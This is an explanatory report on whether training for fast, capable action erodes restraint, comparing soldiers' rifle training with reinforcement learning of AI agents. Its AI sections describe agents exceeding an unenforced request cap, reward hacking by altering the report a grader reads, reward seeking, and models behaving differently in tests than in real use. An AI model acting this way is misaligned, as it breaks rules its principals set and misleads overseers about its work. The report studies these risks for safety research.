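# Does training for fast, capable action erode restraint? Evidence from soldiers, police and AI agents

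## The question and the background it needs

Armies teach soldiers to shoot by having them fire repeatedly at man-shaped targets that pop up for a few seconds and drop when hit. AI agents are language models that use tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to act over many steps. AI companies train them by having them attempt many tasks and rewarding the attempts that end in finished work. Both kinds of training aim for fast, capable action, and both have raised the worry that they erode restraint. A soldier trained to fire on sight may shoot the wrong person, and an agent rewarded for finishing tasks may break a rule to finish one.

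Restraint means holding back from an available action because it is forbidden, unauthorised or likely to harm the wrong target. A rifleman whose weapon has jammed is not showing restraint, and neither is an AI agent that never found a forbidden shortcut, because neither could have taken the action.

*Military-Grade Whack-A-Mole* (Polarek, 2018) describes US Army cadets firing M-4 rifles from prone and kneeling positions on a pop-up range. It was fairly easy to predict where the black silhouettes would appear, but the cadets had to be ready for when they did. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) describes a comparable exercise for an AI agent, built to study rule-breaking. The agent must complete a batch of computing jobs, and can do some of the work locally and send the rest to an outside service. Its instructions cap how many requests it may send, but the software doesn't enforce the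 cap. An agent that exceeds it can complete more real work and so earn a higher score.

### How practice makes a response automatic

In instrumental conditioning, a learner responds to a cue, and the consequence changes how likely it is to respond the same way when the cue returns. (Pavlov's dogs, by contrast, learned that a signal meant food without having to do anything.) *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* gives the usual definitions of reward and punisher. A reward is anything that makes a response more probable when it depends on that response, and a punisher is anything that makes the response less probable. Neither definition requires the learner to feel anything, so the same terms can describe software.

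The pop-up range fits this scheme closely. *TRAINFIRE I* (McFann, Hammes and Taylor, 1955) set out a rifle course for US Army recruits that replaced much of the bull's-eye shooting with olive-drab silhouettes, which appeared briefly, at irregular intervals and at distances the recruit did not know. A silhouette fell when a bullet struck it, so the recruit knew at once whether he had hit it. The researchers' training principles included both repetition and immediate knowledge of results. Dave Grossman, a retired infantry officer and psychologist, later described such ranges in terms of conditioning, in a passage quoted by Kilner (2005) in *Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers*. In his account, the silhouette is the cue, engaging it at once is the response, and the falling target is the reward, with badges, praise and three-day passes to follow. "Realistic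 conditioning" means repeating an action on lifelike cues, with immediate feedback or reward, until the response is nearly automatic.

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) uses rats to explain an experimental test for whether an action is automatic. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then pair the pellets with a drug that makes the rat sick, and afterwards give it the lever again without any pellets. If the rat had been pressing in order to get pellets, it now presses much less. A rat that keeps pressing, even though it would refuse to eat the food, is acting out of habit, which means the cue triggers the response whether or not the rat wants the outcome.

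Long practice helps to produce habits, but Bouton's own experiments suggest that repetition is not enough. When a tone always meant that pressing would earn a pellet, rats formed a habit. When the tone meant this only half the time, at random, rats that earned the same number of rewards kept acting for the goal. He proposes that an animal stops attending to what it is doing once the reward is certain. The difference disappeared when the cue was a lever that slid into the cage, and he does not fully know why. The finding may not apply to soldiers, and the reward on a rifle range is never quite certain, because the target doesn't fall when a soldier misses. Still, it is a reason to ask whether soldiers in practice may shoot every figure they see or must spare some.

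Psychologists also disagree about what a habit is. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) introduces a collection of papers that discuss several alternatives to the standard view that a habit is a direct link between stimulus and response. One alternative, from computer science, is that the learner keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action has brought in each situation, and acts on that estimate without working out the consequences each time. Other contributors hold that even well-practised responses depend on goals, and that people rely on habit when their main goal is to be quick. The dispute matters for soldiers because if practice links a cue directly to firing, they fire before they can judge whether they should, whereas if the habit still depends on a goal, a commander can change the behaviour by changing the goal.

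### What firing rates and task scores run together

A soldier's willingness to fire, speed, accuracy and restraint are separate things, and a single number can easily hide whether he holds fire when he should.

Writers on this subject have relied heavily on the ratio of fire, the share of soldiers in a fight who fire their weapons at the enemy. Later researchers dispute the best-known figure, which is under a quarter for American riflemen in the Second World War. The ratio measures willingness to fire but not restraint. A platoon in which every soldier fired at the enemy would have a perfect ratio even if they also fired at civilians nearby.

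McFann and colleagues instead measured whether recruits could find camouflaged targets and hit them. Their shooting test presented 56 targets and the top score was 56 hits, so recruits never had a reason to hold fire. This fit the researchers' views. They complained that the silhouettes with "friendly" markings in the army's existing course introduced "a hesitancy factor of questionable value". A count of hits cannot show whether recruits who hesitated were wasting time or starting to judge whether to fire, which is nearly the whole question of this report.

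Measuring restraint requires counting two kinds of mistake. Shooting an unarmed person is a false alarm, and failing to shoot a real attacker is a miss. Both are discrimination errors when the shooter failed to tell an attacker from an unarmed person. Someone who never fires makes no false alarms but misses every attacker, so neither count means much alone. Signal detection theory, a set of methods from psychology, separately measures how well a person tells targets from non-targets and how much evidence that person requires before acting.

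Task scores for AI agents have the same defect. An agent's score can rise because the agent got better at the job, because it did more real work with resources it had no permission to use, or because it did less work and altered the report that the scoring program reads. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. A colleague who checked the finished work would catch the altered report but could easily miss the unauthorised resources, since the work itself would be fine. Shen therefore records the reward, the real work done and any breach of a stated rule separately. A breach stays on the record even if the agent later puts things right. Safe completion here means finishing the task without breaking any stated rule.

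### How developers make an AI agent

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build one.

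AI training begins with pretraining. The model is a network of connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. It processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and the training software changes the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result, called a base model, has broad knowledge but no settled habit of declining requests.

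Next, developers train the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. They give it examples of good answers, including refusals. They also collect people's judgments of its outputs and reward the kinds people prefer. The model's own limits on its behavior come largely from this stage.

Then comes work on tasks. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a task, which for an agent means records of a job carried through from one tool call to the next. The model learns to produce the steps it finds in the records. (Developers use fine-tuning to teach refusals too; the word names a method and leaves the purpose open.)

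In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks without worked examples, and training makes the behavior that earned more reward more likely. In one version, GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, a program scores each attempt, and the training software reinforces those that scored above the group's average. The method suits mathematics and programming especially well because a program can check the answers.

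Finally, engineers connect the model to tools and memory, and often to filters that block harmful requests. In practice, the stages overlap and repeat. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public knows little about how companies develop and safeguard most of the advanced models.

A model's skills and limits are stored in the same weights, so each later round of training can disturb what an earlier round taught. Fine-tuning could do this even without a single bad example. If every record shows an agent doing what the user asked, the model gets thousands of examples of going ahead and none of declining. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) is about this risk. Reinforcement learning can weaken limits more directly. If one of eight attempts at a task breaks a rule and scores higher for it, the software reinforces the whole attempt, including the rule-breaking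 step, because it uses only the score. Task-only training is training that rewards the result and ignores whether the model broke rules along the way.

Filters and monitors outside the model do not depend on its weights. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers who combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one fails. An agent that has lost its restraint may therefore still do no harm if it is behind a good filter.

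### Three answers

The most pessimistic answer is that training to act in itself erodes restraint. Moral reluctance, doubt about the target and other things can delay a shot, and practice that shortens the delay leaves less time for all of them. Kilner, a US Army officer, writes that drills and pop-up ranges make soldiers more lethal by "bypassing their moral autonomy". He thinks this is permissible because armies need soldiers who can kill, and he is concerned more with soldiers' guilt afterwards than with wrongful shooting. The parallel claim about AI agents is that enough practice in completing tasks makes them generally inclined to complete tasks, even against instructions. If this is right, more practice should lead to more false alarms and more broken rules, even when nothing in the practice rewarded a wrongful act.

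Others regard restraint as a separate skill that trainers can build alongside action. Kilner also belongs in this group, since he would keep the reflexive drills and add teaching on when killing is justified. He answers the objection that reflection causes hesitation by arguing that soldiers who are sure killing is justified would respond faster, and that those who never understood the justification are more likely to hesitate. No trial backs this argument, and a sceptic could reply that two skills taught together in a classroom may still compete when a soldier has half a second to use both. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) makes a related case about language models that turn harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. It argues that the models master the task before they become harmful. If so, a developer could keep the skill and avoid the harm by stopping training early.

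The remaining answer puts the weight on incentives. Practice in itself does restraint neither good nor harm, and what counts is whether holding back earned reward or lost it during training. Shen gives the idea a precise form. Take a task that an agent can complete within the rules. Let $V_c$ be the best score open to an attempt that keeps the rules, and $V_s$ the best score open to an attempt that breaks one. Restraint is costly when

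$$V_c < V_s.$$

Trainers can respond by subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from every attempt that broke a rule. The best rule-keeping attempt then scores higher than the best shortcut only if $\lambda > V_s - V_c$. For example, if honest work can earn at most $V_c = 0.7$ and a shortcut earns $V_s = 1.0$, the penalty must exceed 0.3. This condition compares the best possible attempts, which a model may not find in training. The same reasoning applies to a rifle range where the instructor deducts points for hitting a friendly silhouette. If the deduction is small and looking twice loses enough hits, a soldier scores highest by shooting at everything.

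Training in which restraint never leads to a worse result can help tell these answers apart. Suppose developers fine-tune a model only on harmless tasks, where no rule prevents it from getting a better result. If training for action itself erodes restraint, the model's limits should weaken anyway, but if incentives decide the matter, the limits should hold. Another useful test is a course that teaches soldiers about restraint in the morning and scores them only on hits in the afternoon. The morning lessons might still work if restraint is a separate skill, but the scoring should outweigh them if incentives decide. The answer may also differ between soldiers and language models.

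### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can supply a mechanism and a direction. It cannot supply a size, and the mechanisms above do not all point the same way.

Wartime testimony comes from people who made decisions with lives at stake, a condition no experimenter can reproduce. But a veteran cannot know how he would have behaved after different training, and an interviewer who counts the men who fired in a battle depends on their memories and on what they will admit.

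Researchers can run comparisons in a laboratory that they cannot run in war. They can assign people to conditions at random, show them armed and unarmed figures, and count how often they shoot the unarmed or fail to shoot the armed. However, the subjects are in no danger and often only press a button. Field records cover real danger and real victims, but they capture shots better than decisions not to shoot. A force that changes its training may also change its weapons or rules in the same years, so the effect of the training can be hard to isolate.

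Training trials come closest to answering the practical question, because trainers can give one group a new course and another the old one, then test both. Even a good trial may not show which parts of the course caused a difference. McFann and colleagues tested their course as a whole, so the comparison could not isolate how much the falling silhouettes contributed.

Researchers can copy a language model, train the copies differently and put each through the same situation dozens of times while software logs every action. This is impossible with people, but researchers give up realism to do it. Shen's main experiments use one small model, with four billion weights, on tasks built for the purpose. Whether the effect of training grows or shrinks in larger models remains untested.

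Developers' own reports cover the strongest models and the training that companies use, but companies choose what to disclose, and outsiders can rarely repeat the work. Restraint is particularly hard to test because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. An agent that follows the rules in a developer's test may therefore not follow them for a customer.

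## Why training to act could weaken restraint, in theory

Suppose a soldier fires at 84% of the attackers on a test range before a shooting course and 93% afterwards. He may have become better at recognising attackers, or more willing to shoot at anyone. Researchers can use signal detection theory to distinguish these two changes if they also count the unarmed figures he shot.

### Recognising a target and being ready to fire

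In the theory, each figure the soldier sees has a single score for how much it looks like an attacker. A raised arm or a dark object in the hand increases the score. Attackers score higher on average than other people, but the two groups overlap, since a man holding a phone in poor light can look more dangerous than a man whose pistol is half hidden. In the standard version, the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width.

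Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the soldier fires. A neutral criterion sits halfway between the peaks, and $c$ measures how far his own criterion lies from there, with negative values meaning that he fires on less evidence. Then

$$\text{hits} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad \text{false alarms} = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right),$$

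where hits are the share of attackers he shoots, false alarms are the share of unarmed people he shoots, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

| Soldier | $d'$ | $c$ | Attackers shot | Unarmed people shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| After, if he only became readier to fire | 2 | −0.5 | 93% | 31% |
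| After, if he only became better at telling them apart | 3 | 0 | 93% | 7% |

The ratio of fire counts only fire at the enemy, so it rises from 84% to 93% whether a soldier becomes readier to fire or learns to tell attackers from unarmed people. A higher ratio alone therefore cannot show which change occurred. If a patrol meets ten attackers and 90 unarmed people, either soldier shoots about nine of the attackers, but the one who became readier to fire also shoots 28 unarmed people, compared with six for the one who learned to tell them apart.

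An AI model's task scores can hide a similar change. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as overstating the correctness of their answers. In some cases, the shortcut became more common while the models' normal performance score held steady or improved.

The theory also gives the criterion that a sensible shooter would choose. Let $p$ be the share of figures that are attackers, $C_{FA}$ the cost of shooting an unarmed person and $C_M$ the cost of missing an attacker. The criterion with the lowest expected cost is

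$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{C_{FA}}{C_M}\right).$$

When $d' = 2$ and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion on a range where 73% of the figures are attackers is −0.5, the same loosening as in the table. On the TRAINFIRE test every figure was a target, so the formula puts no lower limit on the criterion. The best policy was to shoot at whatever appeared, and a recruit who became readier to fire was adapting correctly to the range.

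That criterion becomes a problem if the soldier uses it elsewhere. In a village where one person in ten is an attacker, and the two mistakes are still equally bad, the best criterion is about +1.1. This is so cautious that the soldier would shoot 2% of the unarmed people but only 46% of the attackers. Few armies would accept that, and if a commander thought missing an attacker was nine times as bad as killing a bystander, the best criterion would be neutral again. The right amount of restraint therefore depends on values that training cannot settle. Experiments can test whether a soldier is able to reset his criterion when he leaves the range or whether practice has fixed it.

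### Stopping a shot that has started

So far, the soldier has made one decision about each figure. In a real encounter, he may start to fire and then see something that should stop him. Psychologists commonly model response inhibition, the ability to stop an action one has prepared or begun, as a race between two processes. Seeing the figure starts a process that leads to a shot, and seeing a phone in its hand starts another that leads to stopping. He fires if the first process finishes before the second.

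Some invented numbers show how practice could change the result. Suppose the soldier takes 500 milliseconds to fire on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The phone becomes visible at 200 milliseconds and stopping takes him another 250, so he can prevent any shot he would have fired after 450 milliseconds. About 31% of his shots come sooner than that. If practice cuts his average firing time to 400 milliseconds but changes neither his stopping time nor his ability to recognise a phone, 69% come too soon to stop.

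Frequent "go" trials, in which the right response is to act, could weaken restraint in several ways. Repetition makes the movement faster. If nine figures in ten should be shot, a person who expects to shoot also prepares the movement before the figure appears, which speeds up the response to those nine but leaves less time to stop on the tenth. That person also gets hardly any practice at stopping. Researchers who study inhibition often use frequent "go" trials to make stopping harder, including in some of the shooting studies below.

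The split-second race between acting and stopping has no obvious counterpart in an AI agent, which can usually take another step to check before it acts. If slow stopping accounts for most of the soldiers' false alarms, we can infer rather little from them about language models.

### Learning when to act

A pigeon that gets grain for pecking a green key, but not for pecking a red one, learns to peck only the green one. Psychologists call this stimulus control, meaning that the learner responds to one cue and holds back at another. A pigeon that has only seen the green key has had no reason to notice its colour, and may well peck a red one too.

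Recruits in TRAINFIRE practice learned how to shoot, but the only cue they could learn for when to shoot was a target popping up. If half the silhouettes held phones instead of guns, and the instructor deducted points for hitting those, recruits could score well only by looking at the hands. This practice might raise their sensitivity to the difference between armed and unarmed figures, because the feedback shows them which details matter. Or it might just make them more cautious, so that they shoot fewer unarmed figures but also fewer attackers.

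The cues in training also have to resemble the real ones. A recruit who spares silhouettes with a "friendly" marking has learned to look for the marking, which bystanders in a war do not wear. Software can also pick up the wrong cue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

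An experiment on a small language model comes closer to the soldier's case. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) used GRPO-style training on multiple-choice arithmetic and added a suggested answer to each question. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They trained three copies of the model at each of five settings, in which the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, then tested the copies on questions with wrong suggestions.

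Copies of the model trained with mostly wrong suggestions (10% or 25% right) almost entirely ignored them. When 50% of the suggestions were right, one of the three copies ended up following nearly every wrong suggestion, and at both 75% and 90%, two of the three did. The model could do the arithmetic, since copies trained without suggestions got 99% of the test questions right. Training did not reward agreement itself, but following a suggestion that was usually right usually earned a reward, much as shooting at a silhouette does when every silhouette is a target.

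Copies of a model with identical incentives did not all end up behaving alike, which makes it hard to predict a model's restraint from its rewards alone. The differences may be partly due to what each copy happens to try early on. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how a model's starting behavior affects what reinforcement learning does to it, including through "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

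### How reward reweights old behavior

Soubki and colleagues explain the spread of unrewarded traits with an equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970. Each training update makes some of the model's possible answers more likely and others less. Let $\omega$ be an answer's new probability divided by its old one, and let $s$ be its score on some trait, such as agreeing with a wrong suggestion. For any trait that one can read off the answer itself, the average level $T$ changes by

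$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

The trait becomes more common if the answers that training makes more likely tend to have it, whether or not the trait helped earn the reward. If the trait is acting without asking, rather than agreement, the equation describes a loss of restraint.

In the arithmetic experiment, Soubki and colleagues estimated this covariance at every update, and the total came within 0.016 of the change they measured directly. A close fit was expected, because the equation follows from the definitions and only sampling error could make the two figures differ. The equation also cannot forecast anything by itself, since computing $\omega$ requires the updated model. It does imply that training cannot select a behavior that the model never shows. The researchers found the same in a simulation with fixed tables of answers, where a trait correlated with reward could not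 grow if no answer had it.

To predict where training ends up, one needs a further assumption about the training itself. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, study reinforcement learning that maximises the chance of success minus a penalty for drifting from the old model:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{success}] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

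Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the old one. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull back towards the old model. The researchers treat an answer as following one of a limited number of paths. A path $r$ might be "check for permission, then act" or "act at once", and $g(r)$ is its chance of success, which is also its average reward. At the best possible trade-off, the probability of each path is

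$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained behavior is the old behavior reweighted by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$.

Take an agent that checks first in 60% of its attempts and acts at once in the other 40%. Acting at once earns 1.0. Checking earns 0.9 on average, say because it sometimes uses up the time allowed. After training, the share of attempts in which the agent checks is

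$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4\, e^{(1.0 - 0.9)/\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ this comes to about 36%. With a weaker pull towards the old model, $\beta = 0.02$, it is about 1%. If the two paths earn the same reward, the share stays at 60% for any $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, deducting 0.2 for acting unchecked would instead raise checking to about 80%.

Cho and colleagues turn this into a limit on how far safety can drift. Let $s(r)$ be the chance that a path is safe and $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ its weight. Then

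$$\left|\text{change in safety}\right| \le \frac{\left|\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)\right|}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

with the covariance and the mean taken over the old model's behavior. They present it as an upper bound, though their proof shows that the two sides are equal. If checking counts as safe and acting at once does not, the right-hand side at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.24, which is the drop from 60% to 36%.

The result assumes that, for a given prompt, each path has a fixed chance of success and a fixed chance of being safe, so training can change how often the model checks but not how carefully. It also describes a model that has reached the best trade-off. To get zero drift, Cho and colleagues also assume that success and safety are statistically independent across paths, which makes the covariance zero. They expect this to hold where designers build the reward well, for instance by giving no reward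 outside the target task. Independence seems plausible for a model that practises algebra and is later asked to help with a crime. It is much less plausible when the rule applies inside the task, as with a cap on requests to an outside service, because obeying the cap can reduce the reward.

They also give a bound that does not assume independence. Safety cannot change by more than the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the probabilities have moved. In the example, this bound is 50 percentage points at $\beta = 0.1$, about twice the true drop. At $\beta = 0.02$ it is 120 points, which is uninformative because safety cannot change by more than 100 points.

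The predicted loss of restraint is greater at realistic settings. Cho and colleagues trained their larger model, with 32 billion weights, at $\beta = 0.001$. At that setting, a difference of 0.0007 in average reward would be enough to double the odds of acting at once, so if training ran to its end point, almost any reduction in reward from checking would eliminate it. But they stopped training early, and the models they tested showed little loss of safety on harmful requests, as the section on fine-tuning experiments reports. When skipping a check only rarely does harm, the harm barely lowers the average reward, a problem that also arises in the reinforcement learning experiments.

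Even when rewards are equal, training could still change a model's restraint. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to act immediately in one kind of task may make it more likely to do so in others.

The reward may also affect strategies less directly. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for how strategies compete during training, and concludes that training can push a model away from a strategy that gives correct answers but is less general than its competitors. Training might therefore weaken a habit of checking that suits only some tasks, even if checking never lowered the reward. None of this mathematics covers fine-tuning on records of finished jobs, where the model learns to copy the records and receives no reward.

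### Varied training and the pursuit of reward

Developers train agents on many kinds of task, and this variety may affect which traits spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, which means working out what the grader will score highly and doing that.

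A simplified case shows why. Suppose every successful update multiplies the strength of the strategy behind it by 1.1, and reward seeking starts a thousand times weaker than an ordinary habit such as running the tests. After 100 updates on one kind of task, both have grown equally, so reward seeking is still a thousand times weaker. If the 100 updates are instead spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each with its own useful habit, each habit gets ten updates and grows 2.6-fold. Reward seeking works on all ten kinds, so it gets all 100 updates and grows nearly 14,000-fold, which leaves it about five times stronger than any single habit.

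This arithmetic leaves out much, including the possibility that honest effort is just as general as reward seeking. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post about a toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start.

The worry is that a reward seeker would follow a rule only while it expects that breaking it would reduce its reward. Penalizing it for breaking rules would then teach it to avoid penalties. Evidence on whether training produces such models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of reinforcement learning and used invented documents to teach each one that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the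 study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect.

### Predictions that separate the three answers

In signal detection theory, if restraint is a separate skill, lessons in judgment should raise sensitivity. If restraint depends on incentives, the criterion should shift with the scoring. The table lists the results to expect from three tests under each of the three answers.

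| Test | Practice erodes restraint | Restraint is a separate skill | Incentives decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much practice in acting, with equal reward for checking first | False alarms and broken rules increase with practice | Little change | No change: an agent that checked 60% of the time still does |
| Added lessons in judgment, while the score counts only hits or finished tasks | Further practice in acting wears the lessons away | Sensitivity rises and stays up | The scoring outweighs the lessons |
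| The same practice, with larger deductions for wrongful action | Some damage remains even when restraint pays | People and models grow more cautious but no better at telling cases apart | Restraint increases with the deduction |

For an AI agent, the incentive explanation also implies how much checking should decline. In the formula from Cho and colleagues, the logarithm of the odds of checking falls by the reward gap divided by $\beta$, so doubling the gap should double the fall. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model with different reward gaps.

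A reward seeker could pass the test that deducts reward for breaking the rule and still lack restraint elsewhere. Researchers therefore also need to test trained agents on tasks where breaking the rule would earn more reward and the agent has reason to believe it won't be penalized.

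## Firing rates in war: the historical claim and its evidence

The best-known evidence that practice can make soldiers readier to fire is a set of three firing rates, most of them poorly supported. S. L. A. Marshall, a newspaperman who became an army historian, reported that in the Second World War at most a quarter of American infantrymen in a fight fired at the enemy, and that in Korea 55% did. Dave Grossman's *On Killing* (1995) compared these figures with a rate of 90 to 95% for Vietnam and attributed the rise to changes in how armies taught shooting. If Grossman is right, realistic conditioning changed what people did in real danger, on a scale no laboratory could match.

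### Marshall's figures

Marshall gathered the survivors of a fight and questioned them together until their accounts fit together. He first did this on the Pacific island of Makin in November 1943, after a night battle that even the commanders could not make sense of. He then did similar work in Europe and drew a general lesson from it in *Men Against Fire* (1947). American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn’t Shoot*, a 1989 article by Fredric Smoler, quotes the main passages. In one, Marshall advises commanders to expect no more than a quarter of their men to do any real fighting, however well trained and seasoned they are. Of the others he wrote, "These men may face danger but they will not fight." In another passage, however, he puts the average at 15% and gives a quarter as the best that the most aggressive companies managed.

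These passages define a firer differently. For the 25% figure, Marshall excluded both men who would not fire and men who would not "persist" in firing, so a soldier who shot twice and stopped would be a non-firer. For the 15% figure, a man counted as a firer if he used any weapon against the enemy at any point in the engagement. The second test is much easier to pass, so it should have produced the higher number.

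Marshall also gave several explanations, which don't fit together well. He thought that a minority does most of the work in any workplace, including a rifle company, and that fear paralyses people. He also thought that American soldiers had grown up in a civilisation that taught them not to kill, which made them hesitate to fire even though they were hardly aware of it. Only this last explanation comes close to restraint in the sense used here. Training that cured soldiers of freezing in terror would not have reduced their restraint.

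The Korean figure came from a trip Marshall made for the army's Operations Research Office in the winter of 1950–51.

### The training that got the credit

Marshall said that the army eventually adopted his remedies. Writers now usually credit the pop-up range, with its falling silhouettes, badges and passes. In the US Army, this came out of the TRAINFIRE project, which began with a letter that Howard Sarvis of New Meadows, Idaho, sent to President Eisenhower in June 1953 with ideas about rifle shooting. Officials passed it to the army's contract researchers. In their introduction, McFann and colleagues quoted Sarvis's belief that many American soldiers in Korea did not fire at all, and added that hastily trained replacements in the Second World War had often failed to fire.

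They did not test that, though. They trained 270 recruits, some on the new course at Fort Benning, some on the conventional course at the same base under equally inexperienced instructors, and some on the conventional course at Fort Jackson. Each recruit then shot at 56 targets on a partly wooded range. Recruits from the new course hit 22.8 on average, and the two conventional groups hit 21.1 and 19.0. The gain was modest, but the new course also took 16 fewer hours and used 34 fewer rounds per man.

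The recruits improved more at finding targets. In a separate test, a camouflaged soldier lay still in the grass, then moved a little, then a lot, and finally fired a blank. Men from the new course spotted him before he moved in an average of 2.0 out of 14 trials, compared with 1.3 and 1.0 for the other two groups.

McFann and colleagues examined whether the new group had scored better simply by shooting more, and concluded that it had not. The three groups averaged 22.1, 23.4 and 26.6 misses per man. Adding hits to misses gives the trial's closest equivalent to a firing rate, which was about 45 rounds per man in every group, at 56 targets. The recruits became better at seeing and hitting targets, which looks more like a gain in sensitivity than a looser criterion for firing. But the trial cannot settle that point, because the range had no bystanders, and it cannot show what the same men would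 have done under fire.

A bigger difficulty is that TRAINFIRE came too late to have raised firing in Korea. The recruits trained in September and October 1954, more than a year after the armistice, and the army did not publish the course as a field manual until *Rifle marksmanship course Trainfire I* (Department of the Army, 1957). A defender of the conditioning explanation could reply that the older course already included a quick-fire range with some crude pop-up and moving figures. But as McFann and colleagues describe it, recruits on that course had 30 hours of preparatory instruction before firing a shot, and then did most of their shooting at known distances or at silhouettes in plain view. If that was enough conditioning to double or triple the ratio of fire, TRAINFIRE was hardly needed for that purpose.

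### Grossman's argument and his safeguard

Grossman argues that most people resist killing another human being so strongly that soldiers have often died in battle without overcoming that resistance. In his account, bull's-eye shooting taught soldiers to handle a rifle but did not reduce the resistance. Frightened soldiers fall back on what they have rehearsed, so an army that wants them to shoot at people needs realistic conditioning. Grossman has described the difference between 15% firing in Normandy and 90% in the Falklands War of 1982 as a sixfold increase in combat effectiveness.

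The evidence for an inborn resistance to killing is thin. Chimpanzees, wolves and lions all kill their own kind, and people kill each other over insults. But the argument about training does not require the resistance to be inborn, since resistance that came from upbringing or plain fear would be enough.

Grossman argues that this training has a safeguard against indiscriminate shooting, because armies and police forces condition people to fire only under authority. He contrasts it with violent video games, which in his view reward children for shooting with nobody there to forbid it. In terms of stimulus control, permission is supposed to become part of the soldier's cue to fire, much as a trained pigeon pecks a green key but not a red one.

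To teach recruits to wait for permission, training has to include targets that appear when they don't have permission to shoot. On a rifle range, an instructor gives permission to fire before the targets come up. A recruit who has learned to shoot whenever a figure appears will therefore behave the same as one who has learned to shoot only when a figure appears and someone has given permission. To tell them apart, an instructor would have to raise targets during a ceasefire. Instructors are strict with anyone who fires before the order, which gives Grossman's claim some support, but they do this to keep people on the range safe, and recruits rarely have a tempting target in front of them at the time.

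Orders also give soldiers much clearer guidance on when to shoot than on whom to shoot. An order to open fire on a tree line does not help a rifleman decide whether to shoot a man running out of it. Obedience can cause violence as easily as prevent it. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65% of subjects gave a stranger what they believed was a lethal electric shock because an experimenter told them to. A soldier conditioned to fire only under authority is at best as careful as the person giving the orders. We need crime records and field inquiries to find out whether the safeguard holds once soldiers leave the range.

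### Looking for the interviews

Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, looked for the data behind *Men Against Fire* and published his findings in 1988. American Heritage summarizes them. Marshall put the number of rifle companies he had interviewed at about 400 in the book, 603 in lectures at Leavenworth and "something over 500" by 1957. He also said that a proper interview took two to four days. At that pace, by Spiller's most generous estimate, Marshall would have finished 400 companies in October or November 1946, about when he was writing the book.

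Marshall's letters contain no hint that he was collecting statistics, and his surviving notebooks show no sign of the calculations he would have needed. John Westover, the assistant who sat in on most of the European interviews, did not remember him asking who had failed to fire. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in Europe and took the 15% figure as an insult to his men, found the only interview notes that had surfaced by 1989 in the archive of a National Guard division in Maryland. In the notes, soldiers repeatedly describe firing their weapons, but there are no questions about the ratio of fire.

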